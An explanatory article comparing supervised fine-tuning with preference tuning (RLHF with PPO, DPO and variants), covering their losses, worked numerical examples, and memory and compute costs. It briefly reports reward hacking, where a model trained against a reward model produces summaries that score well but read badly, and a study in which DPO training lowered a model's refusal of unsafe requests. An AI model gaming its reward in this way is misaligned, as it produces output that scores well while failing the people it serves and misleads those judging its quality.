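# Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Preference Alignment: Cost, Task Performance and First-Stage Training

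## The two ways to fine-tune a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning are two ways to turn a general language model into one that does a particular job, or into an assistant that does many. SFT trains the model on example answers to imitate. Preference tuning, which many papers call preference alignment, trains it on judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers can use either method alone, but they train most assistants with both, starting with SFT.

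A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of every possible next token. It generates an answer by repeatedly choosing a next token and appending it to the text. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, or parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining sets these weights by running the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights afterwards to make the model useful, including SFT and preference tuning.

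### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a request by adding more text like it instead of answering. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), GPT-3, the company's base model, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, because a line like the prompt probably appears in a list of similar lines somewhere on the web. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), comparing the prompt to "text on a random webpage". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the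 training objective, since predicting the next token of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

GPT-3 already had the knowledge to answer, and users could often get an answer by putting a few worked examples before the request. OpenAI therefore described its fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" existing abilities, and noted that this took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the moon question in plain words, and labelers much preferred it to GPT-3.

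### One forum post, two kinds of training data

Summarizing shows the difference between the two methods well, because both can use the same text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on posts from Reddit, where long posts often end with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two.

The data files for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) include a post to a legal advice forum about a car accident under Dutch law. The poster was crossing a junction where the other driver had right of way. The other car hit the poster's car near the back seat and pushed it two or three metres into a street light. The other driver denies speeding, and the poster wants someone to work out the speed from the damage. The poster's own summary says roughly the same and ends by asking, "how can i get such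 an investigation ? if at all possible."

The post and the poster's summary already form a complete training example for SFT, called a demonstration. The post is the prompt, and the summary is the answer to imitate. Training raises the probability of that summary, token by token, given the post. Nothing in the example marks which features of the summary matter, so the model is trained to reproduce the lower-case "i" and the stray space before the question mark as well as the question about an investigation.

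The file also contains a second summary of the post, written by a model. It begins "car accident caused me 2-3m damage to my car", which garbles the distance the car slid, and it doesn't mention an investigation. A paid labeler compared the two summaries and chose the poster's. A prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer is called a preference pair, and it is the usual training example for preference tuning.

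The labeler's choice shows only that the poster's summary was better than the alternative, not that it was good. Labelers wrote down how they understood each summary before they saw the post, and this labeler's note on the preferred summary reads "Unclear what happened." The pair adds an example of what to avoid, which the demonstration lacks.

The two kinds of data don't have to be equal in size or cover the same posts. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a public re-run of the method on an open model, used 116,722 posts with one summary each for SFT and 92,858 comparisons for the preference stage.

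### The usual order of the stages

The classic way to use preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This may take a million outputs, too many for people to grade, so RLHF trains a second model to grade them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three phases, and InstructGPT's training included all three.

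Preference alignment starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers requests instead of continuing their text. Developers also use it as the SFT baseline to measure what later stages add.

The SFT model then generates several answers to each prompt, and labelers rank them. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts in this phase, with four to nine answers each. Ranking is efficient because a single ordering of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give higher scores to the kind of answer labelers prefer. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

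In the last phase, the SFT model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the SFT model's weights. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts in this phase, with no human labels. The answers are called on-policy data because the model being trained generates them, whereas demonstrations normally come from outside the model. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the summarization models trained for a million rounds, each with one summary and one score.

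A reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, so a model trained against it can produce outputs that score well but read terribly. OpenAI's account includes a summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and gets worse. To prevent this, the RL phase subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from a reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model.

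Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which shortens the process to SFT followed by DPO. DPO trains the model directly on the preference pairs. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the reference model. It needs no separate reward model, and the model generates no new answers during training.

The shorter DPO pipeline still uses SFT. The SFT model generates the answers that labelers compare and serves as the starting point for DPO, and a frozen copy of it is the reference model. Teams often reuse public preference data and may not have access to the SFT model behind it. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone before running DPO.

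In practice, SFT comes first because preference tuning and RL run into trouble on a base model that does not yet produce the right kind of answer, a problem called the cold start. If a model asked for a summary writes three more forum posts instead, labelers have no useful choice to make and there is little for a reward model to reward. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert states that modern RLHF models always go through SFT first, although the recipes of 2026 add many more stages after it.

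SFT and preference tuning can each use either full fine-tuning or low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, so the hardware has to hold a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weight) and other working data for each one, and each task produces its own full-sized copy of the model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, which takes much less memory. A fair comparison of SFT and preference tuning has to use the same approach for both.

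### Preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods of post-training: SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR doesn't use anyone's preferences. Instead, a program checks the answer, for example by testing whether a calculation is correct or whether code passes its tests. The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, described in *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026). DeepSeek trained it by RL without any SFT first, using fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. Its accuracy on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

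RLVR and the last phase of RLHF use much the same methods, and both are called "RL", so a paper that compares "SFT versus RL" may be about either one. Recent comparisons are mostly about RLVR, because interest has shifted to it since reasoning models appeared. Computing has also shifted toward post-training and RL. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the analysts SemiAnalysis that their share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing grew from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026.

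If a study found that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beats SFT on mathematics problems, that would be at best weak evidence that preference tuning would beat SFT at summarizing. The reward in mathematics comes from a checker that is nearly always right, while a reward model learns from people, who often disagree. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The study's cost figures would not apply to preference tuning either, because RLVR needs neither labelers nor a trained reward model. RLVR does need questions with checkable answers, which excludes requests such as "summarize this post."

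*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by where the training answers come from. Ordinary DPO belongs with SFT because both learn from a fixed set of answers, while RLHF with PPO belongs with RLVR because both learn from answers the model generates during training. If RL does better in an experiment because of those fresh answers, RLHF with PPO may well share the advantage while DPO does not, even though PPO and DPO can start from the same preference pairs.

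| Method | Where the training answers come from | What the training signal is |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, in advance | The answer itself, as something to imitate |
| DPO | Usually the SFT model, in advance | A verdict between two answers |
| RLHF with PPO | The model in training | A score from a reward model |
| RLVR | The model in training | A program's check |

### What "cheaper" can mean

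Anyone choosing between SFT and preference tuning needs to know how much computing, data and engineering effort each method takes, how well each performs on a single task, and, for a model that will go through both, which should come first. The method that needs less of one resource does not always need less of the others.

SFT takes less computing than RLHF because it makes only a few passes over existing answers, whereas RLHF has to generate answers during training and run several models at once. Computing is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The RL phase of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours. DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so the computing it needs is much closer to that of SFT.

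Lambert's textbook describes both SFT and DPO as relatively easy to implement and says that RL needs a far larger investment in infrastructure. A team that finds RLHF too hard to run can still consider DPO for preference tuning.

The cost of data can change which method is cheaper. Judging responses is often easier than writing them, which Rafailov and colleagues give as the reason researchers moved from demonstrations to preferences. But the cost also depends on what data already exists. Reddit posters had already written their summaries for free, while the comparisons took about 80 contractors paid by the hour. SFT may likewise be cheaper in every respect for a company with years of good replies from its support staff. A company that wants expert medical explanations and has none on file might well find it cheaper to pay doctors to choose between drafts than to write the explanations.

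The summarizing study leaves the question open. Preference tuning clearly improved on SFT, but the SFT models had learned from whatever summaries the posters had written. OpenAI says cost kept it from spending a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations and training on those.

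## What each method learns from one training example

SFT and preference tuning adjust the same weights in the same way. Both compute a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's probabilities fit the training example better, and then change every weight slightly to lower the loss. What the model learns from an example therefore depends on how the method defines the loss.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

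A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the SFT loss is this sum with its sign reversed:

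$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.09. With natural logarithms, the tokens add 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11 to the loss, for a total of 2.41. Two thirds of this comes from the second token because it has the lowest probability. If training raises that token's probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.71.

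SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. The main change, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, is that developers usually mask the prompt, so only the answer's tokens count toward the loss.

A demonstration contains no information about which other answers are bad, or how bad they are, and the SFT gradient reflects this. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the demonstration's token has probability $p$, the gradient pushes its score up in proportion to $1-p$ and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose a summary of the Dutch car accident reads "two metres", and after "two" the model gives "metres" a probability of 0.5, "meters" 0.3 and "miles" 0.2. The pushes are then +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The harmless American spelling is pushed down more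 than the absurd distance because the model gave it a higher probability.

SFT can make bad answers more probable. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small open model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a public set of preference pairs, and also tracked the probability of the rejected answers. Both kinds became more probable together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones. Two replies to the same message share a subject, a format and many phrases, so a change to the weights that favors one will often favor the other.

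### From preferences to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about how people make them. RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The chance that a labeler prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

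The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the labeler is equally likely to choose either answer. If they differ by 1, the labeler has a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show how far apart the rewards of two answers to a prompt are, but not how good either answer is.

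In RLHF, the reward model learns by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The reinforcement learning phase then looks for the language model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model generates. The second penalizes the model for differing from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward.

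### How DPO does without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through the algebra line by line. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one. With the prompt $x$ left out of the notation for brevity, dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

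$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Summed over all answers, these products don't come to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each one by their total, $Z$, fixes this. The expression is then a KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

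$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The target of RLHF is the reference model with its answer probabilities reweighted by reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Nobody can compute this directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

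$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels. The last step is to put the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeler's choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

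This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\Delta(y)$ in place of the reward, where $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training.

### One preference pair, worked through

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 nats relative to the reference model and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The gap between the two changes is 5 nats, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. Before training, the model and its reference were identical, so the gap was zero and the loss was 0.69.

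The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket holds the update that SFT would make on the chosen answer, minus the update that SFT would make on the rejected one. The weight $w$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model, using DPO's stand-in rewards, gives to the opposite verdict. It shrinks as the gap grows:

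| Gap in favor of the chosen answer | Modeled chance that a labeler prefers it | Loss | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 nats | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 nats | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 nats | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Pairs that the model already ranks well therefore have little effect on training, and most of the effect comes from pairs it still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight $w$, the model could degenerate. This fits the formula, because without $w$ training would keep pushing the rejected answer down at full strength, however well the model already ranked the pair.

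A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink sooner, which keeps the model close to its reference. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weight falls to 0.12 after 4 nats. Staying close is a drawback if the desired answers differ greatly from the reference model's. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran DPO directly on a base model that often answered math problems with a single word or phrase, although the pairs required step-by-step reasoning. Lowering $\beta$ improved the model's scores slightly.

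"Ranks well" here means relative to the reference model. If the reference model made the rejected answer 100 times as probable as the chosen one, a difference of 4.6 nats, then a gap of 4 nats relative to that model still leaves the rejected answer more probable. This seems to be common. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

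### Why the chosen answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap. In the worked pair, the chosen answer went up by 2 nats and the rejected one went down by 3, a gap of 5 nats. If the chosen answer had instead gone down by 2 and the rejected one down by 7, the gap would be the same and the loss would still be 0.47. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that training can keep lowering the loss through the rejected answer alone, whatever happens to the chosen one.

 

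In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement, and show that it can happen even with a single training prompt and one-token answers. They used DPO to train three open models on a prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. In every setting, the chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

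Their explanation is geometric. The model represents the prompt as a list of numbers and each token in its vocabulary as another, and a token scores highly when its list lines up with the prompt's. DPO moves the prompt's list toward "No" and away from "Never", along the difference between those two lists. Whatever the two words have in common, presumably including their negative meaning, largely cancels out. What remains can line up better with "Yes" than with "No", so training can raise the score of "Yes" more. For longer answers, under this theory, the chosen answer tends to lose more probability the more similarly the model represents the two answers internally.

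Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but it can also move to much worse ones. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen answers also fell on a test set. The drop tends to persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. Part of the reason may be that the data doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference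 Optimization* (2025) shows that an answer missing from the dataset gets no preference signal. Still, developers have trained many good models with DPO, and Lambert writes in the textbook that the practical impact of displacement is not well known.

### The better of two weak answers

Even when DPO works as intended, a model learns from a pair only how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, warns that a chosen answer can still have problems if it was just the better of two weak candidates. If both summaries of the car accident were equally unclear about who had right of way, a model couldn't learn from that pair to be clearer about it.

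An ordinary pair doesn't record how much its two answers differ either, and sometimes they may hardly differ at all. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded choice only 70–80% of the time. Some of the mismatches are surely the reward model's mistakes, but the researchers also suspect arbitrary choices between nearly identical answers. DPO initially gives such a pair the same weight as a clear one.

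Learning from differences also means that the chosen answer doesn't have to be excellent. Lambert describes an approach called Delta Learning, based on the idea that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and their rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one fiftieth the size. SFT has only one answer to learn from and pulls the model toward it, flaws included, so a mediocre answer is likely to do more damage as a demonstration than as the chosen answer in a pair.

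### One step of PPO

Another chapter summary from Manning shows the order of a PPO step. First, the model in training generates an answer to a prompt. The reward model then gives the answer a score, say 1.5. Next, the frozen reference model computes the log-probability of the same answer. If this is −45 and the model in training gives −40, the log-probability has risen by 5 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves a combined reward of 1.0.

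The last part of the step is the update. PPO compares the combined reward with the reward it expected for this prompt, which a further network usually estimates. If it expected 0.7, the answer has an advantage of 0.3, and the update makes the answer more probable. A negative advantage would make it less probable. To keep any one batch of answers from changing the model too much, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

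where $A$ is the advantage and $q$ is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good answer earns nothing more once it has become 20% more probable. Classic PPO does this calculation for each token, but as Lambert notes, many RLHF programs treat the whole answer as a single action. The model then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

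PPO trains on answers the model generates during training, so if a bad answer becomes more likely, the model will eventually generate it and the reward model can give it a low score. DPO lacks this protection on a fixed dataset. The protection only works if the reward model, which learned from the same kind of comparisons as DPO, scores the answer correctly.

### What KTO, SimPO and ORPO remove

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, most of which change the loss to do without something DPO needs.

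Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, such as replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. As in DPO, the measure of an answer is its change relative to the reference model, $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With no second answer to compare it to, KTO uses a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Leaving out constants, the loss is

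$$-\lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) \ \text{ for a good answer}, \qquad -\lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) \ \text{ for a bad one}$$

KTO's factors $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad answers. On Llama-7B, KTO still did better than DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats hard examples. Its gradient is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which peaks at 0.25 at the reference point and falls toward zero on either side. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer labeled good that sits 50 nats below the reference point gets a weight of only 0.007, whereas DPO gives a pair misranked by 50 nats a weight of 0.99. KTO's small weight helps if the label is wrong, but it may prevent the model from learning a correctly labeled example that is merely difficult.

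Simple preference optimization (SimPO) keeps the pairs and removes the reference model, which saves memory. Meng and colleagues wanted the loss to track the probabilities that the model actually uses to generate text, so they replaced the log-ratio with an answer's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

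Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the rejected one has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −15. The rejected answer has the higher total only because it is shorter. The chosen answer has the higher average per token, −1.0 compared with −1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss is again 0.47. SimPO's loss still depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it doesn't rule out displacement, and training normally still starts from an SFT model.

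Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage as well as the reference model. It adds a preference term to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If it is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the preference term is 0.51. Hong and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 for the open model Mistral 7B, which would reduce this to 0.05, compared with 0.69 per token from the SFT term. ORPO is thus mostly SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected answer, and the SFT term counteracts displacement by raising the chosen answer's probability.

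Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges chat answers. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### When there are only two possible answers

For some tasks, a preference pair adds almost no information to a demonstration. Suppose a model has to say whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". A demonstration gives the right label, and a preference pair only adds the other label as the rejected answer. Anyone who has the demonstration can therefore write the pair without further labeling.

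The losses nearly coincide as well. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the right label's probability divided by the wrong label's. If the model puts all its probability on the two labels, the right one has probability $\sigma(z)$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's value of $z$. Both losses fall as $z$ rises. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each label 50%, they are identical. Displacement is impossible here, because any probability the wrong label loses has to go to the right one.

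SFT eases off an example sooner than DPO does. As the probability of the right label rises from 50% to 98%, the weight on an SFT example drops from 0.50 to 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reference model, which gives each label a probability of 50%, DPO's weight drops only to 0.40, so more training on the pair keeps making the model more confident.

Real models can also put probability on tokens other than the two labels, and DPO can shift probability from the preferred label to those tokens. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while the probability of variants such as "yes" rose. A human reader would accept "yes", but a program that looks for the exact label would count it as wrong. Comparing only the probabilities of the two labels avoids this problem.

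With more than two labels, a demonstration contains more information than a single preference pair. If there are ten possible topics, the correct label rules out the other nine, while a pair rules out only one, so it would take nine pairs to provide the same information as one label.

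## Memory, arithmetic and GPU time

How a method learns also largely determines how much computing it needs. SFT runs one model on one answer per example, DPO runs two models on two answers, and RLHF with PPO usually keeps four models loaded. Memory, arithmetic and running time increase by different factors from one method to the next. DPO, for instance, needs only slightly more memory than SFT but well over twice the arithmetic.

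### What has to fit in memory

Training a model takes far more GPU memory than running it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, put the memory requirement at 18 bytes per parameter for full fine-tuning with AdamW, a standard optimizer (an algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights). A typical breakdown is 6 bytes for the weight (stored in both 16-bit and 32-bit form), 4 bytes for its gradient, and 8 bytes for two running averages that AdamW uses to set the size of each update. A frozen model needs only the 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes per parameter.

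A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 126 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen. Adding up the models gives the estimate for each method:

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Language model | None | 126 GB |
| DPO | Language model | Reference model | 140 GB |
| RLHF with PPO | Language model, critic | Reference model, reward model | 280 GB |

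Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the critic, the network that predicts how much reward to expect. The memory estimate assumes that the critic is as large as the language model and is also trained, so it adds another 126 GB. DPO needs only 11% more memory than SFT. The H100, a GPU used in many of the studies below, has 80 GB of memory, so at this model size SFT and DPO each need at least two H100s and PPO needs at least four.

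The estimates leave out activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps until it has computed the gradients. Activations grow with the number of tokens in a batch. A batch of 16 preference pairs contains 32 answers, so DPO needs roughly twice as much memory for activations as SFT for 16 demonstrations of the same length. Processing fewer pairs at a time reduces this memory use but may leave the GPU less busy.

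DPO can also train without keeping the frozen reference model in memory. The only value the loss needs from the reference model is each answer's log-probability, which doesn't change on a fixed dataset. A program can therefore compute and save these values in advance, then unload the model. For 10,000 pairs, the file holds 20,000 numbers and takes up less than a tenth of a megabyte. DPO's memory estimate falls to 126 GB, the same as SFT's. PPO can't do this because it generates its answers during training.

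LoRA saves much more memory. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the matrices added to a 7-billion-parameter model had about 160 million parameters. At 18 bytes per parameter, they take 2.9 GB. The frozen original weights take about 14 GB, so the total is around 17 GB instead of 126, which fits on one GPU with room for activations. DPO with LoRA also doesn't need a second copy of the weights for the reference model. If the weights from SFT have already been merged in, switching off the added matrices restores the reference model.

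Teams that run PPO with full fine-tuning have to find memory elsewhere. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a re-run of OpenAI's summarization work on machines with eight H100s. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the program still had to move the reference and reward models to the computer's main memory, which is slower to access. The critic also increases GPU use in other kinds of RL. *Follow the Winners* (2026) used RL on the puzzle game Sokoban, with rewards from the game instead of preferences. PPO used four GPUs, while two algorithms without a critic used two each.

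### Counting the operations

The arithmetic is easy to estimate from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Running the model on one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token.

Take a model with $N$ parameters and a dataset whose demonstrations contain $T$ tokens in total, counting both prompts and answers. One pass of SFT costs

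$$C_{\text{SFT}} = 6NT$$

DPO has two answers for every prompt, so it trains on $2T$ tokens if the rejected answers are as long as the chosen ones. The reference model also has to read all of them:

$$C_{\text{DPO}} = 6N(2T) + 2N(2T) = 16NT$$

For 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, $T$ is 5 million. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SFT then takes $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per pass over the data and DPO takes $6.4 \times 10^{17}$, or 2.7 times as many.

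Neither number is large by current standards. An H100 that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, would finish the SFT pass in 10 minutes and the DPO pass in 27. The difference in arithmetic is unlikely to decide which method a team uses at this scale.

The ratio also depends on the number of passes. If the program saves the reference model's log-probabilities, it computes them only once, so the ratio falls to 2.2 over three passes. Developers often make more passes in SFT than in DPO. *MSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists the SFT settings of several open models, most of which were trained for two or more passes over their data. Two passes of SFT take $12NT$ operations, so a single pass of DPO on the same number of examples would take only a third more compute.

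DPO looks worse on tasks with long inputs and short answers. Suppose the model has to read a 490-token document and answer with a topic label. A simple DPO program runs the document through the model twice, once with the right label and once with a wrong one, and does the same with the reference model. This still takes 2.7 times as much computation as SFT, although the two sequences differ only in their last few tokens.

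PPO has to generate and score answers before training on them. In a simplified version where all four models are the same size and each prompt gets one answer, the language model generates the answer, and the reward model, reference model and critic each read it. These steps take about $8NT$. Training the language model and the critic on the answer adds $12NT$, for a total of $20NT$, or 3.3 times the compute of an SFT pass. PPO often reuses each batch of answers for several updates, and each further update adds $12NT$. With four updates per batch, the total is $56NT$, more than nine times the compute of an SFT pass.

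### Why generating answers takes so long

These counts still understate PPO's running time, because generation uses a GPU inefficiently. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model generates them one at a time, and the GPU has to fetch every weight from memory again for each new token. In SFT and DPO the whole answer already exists, so the model can process all its tokens at once.

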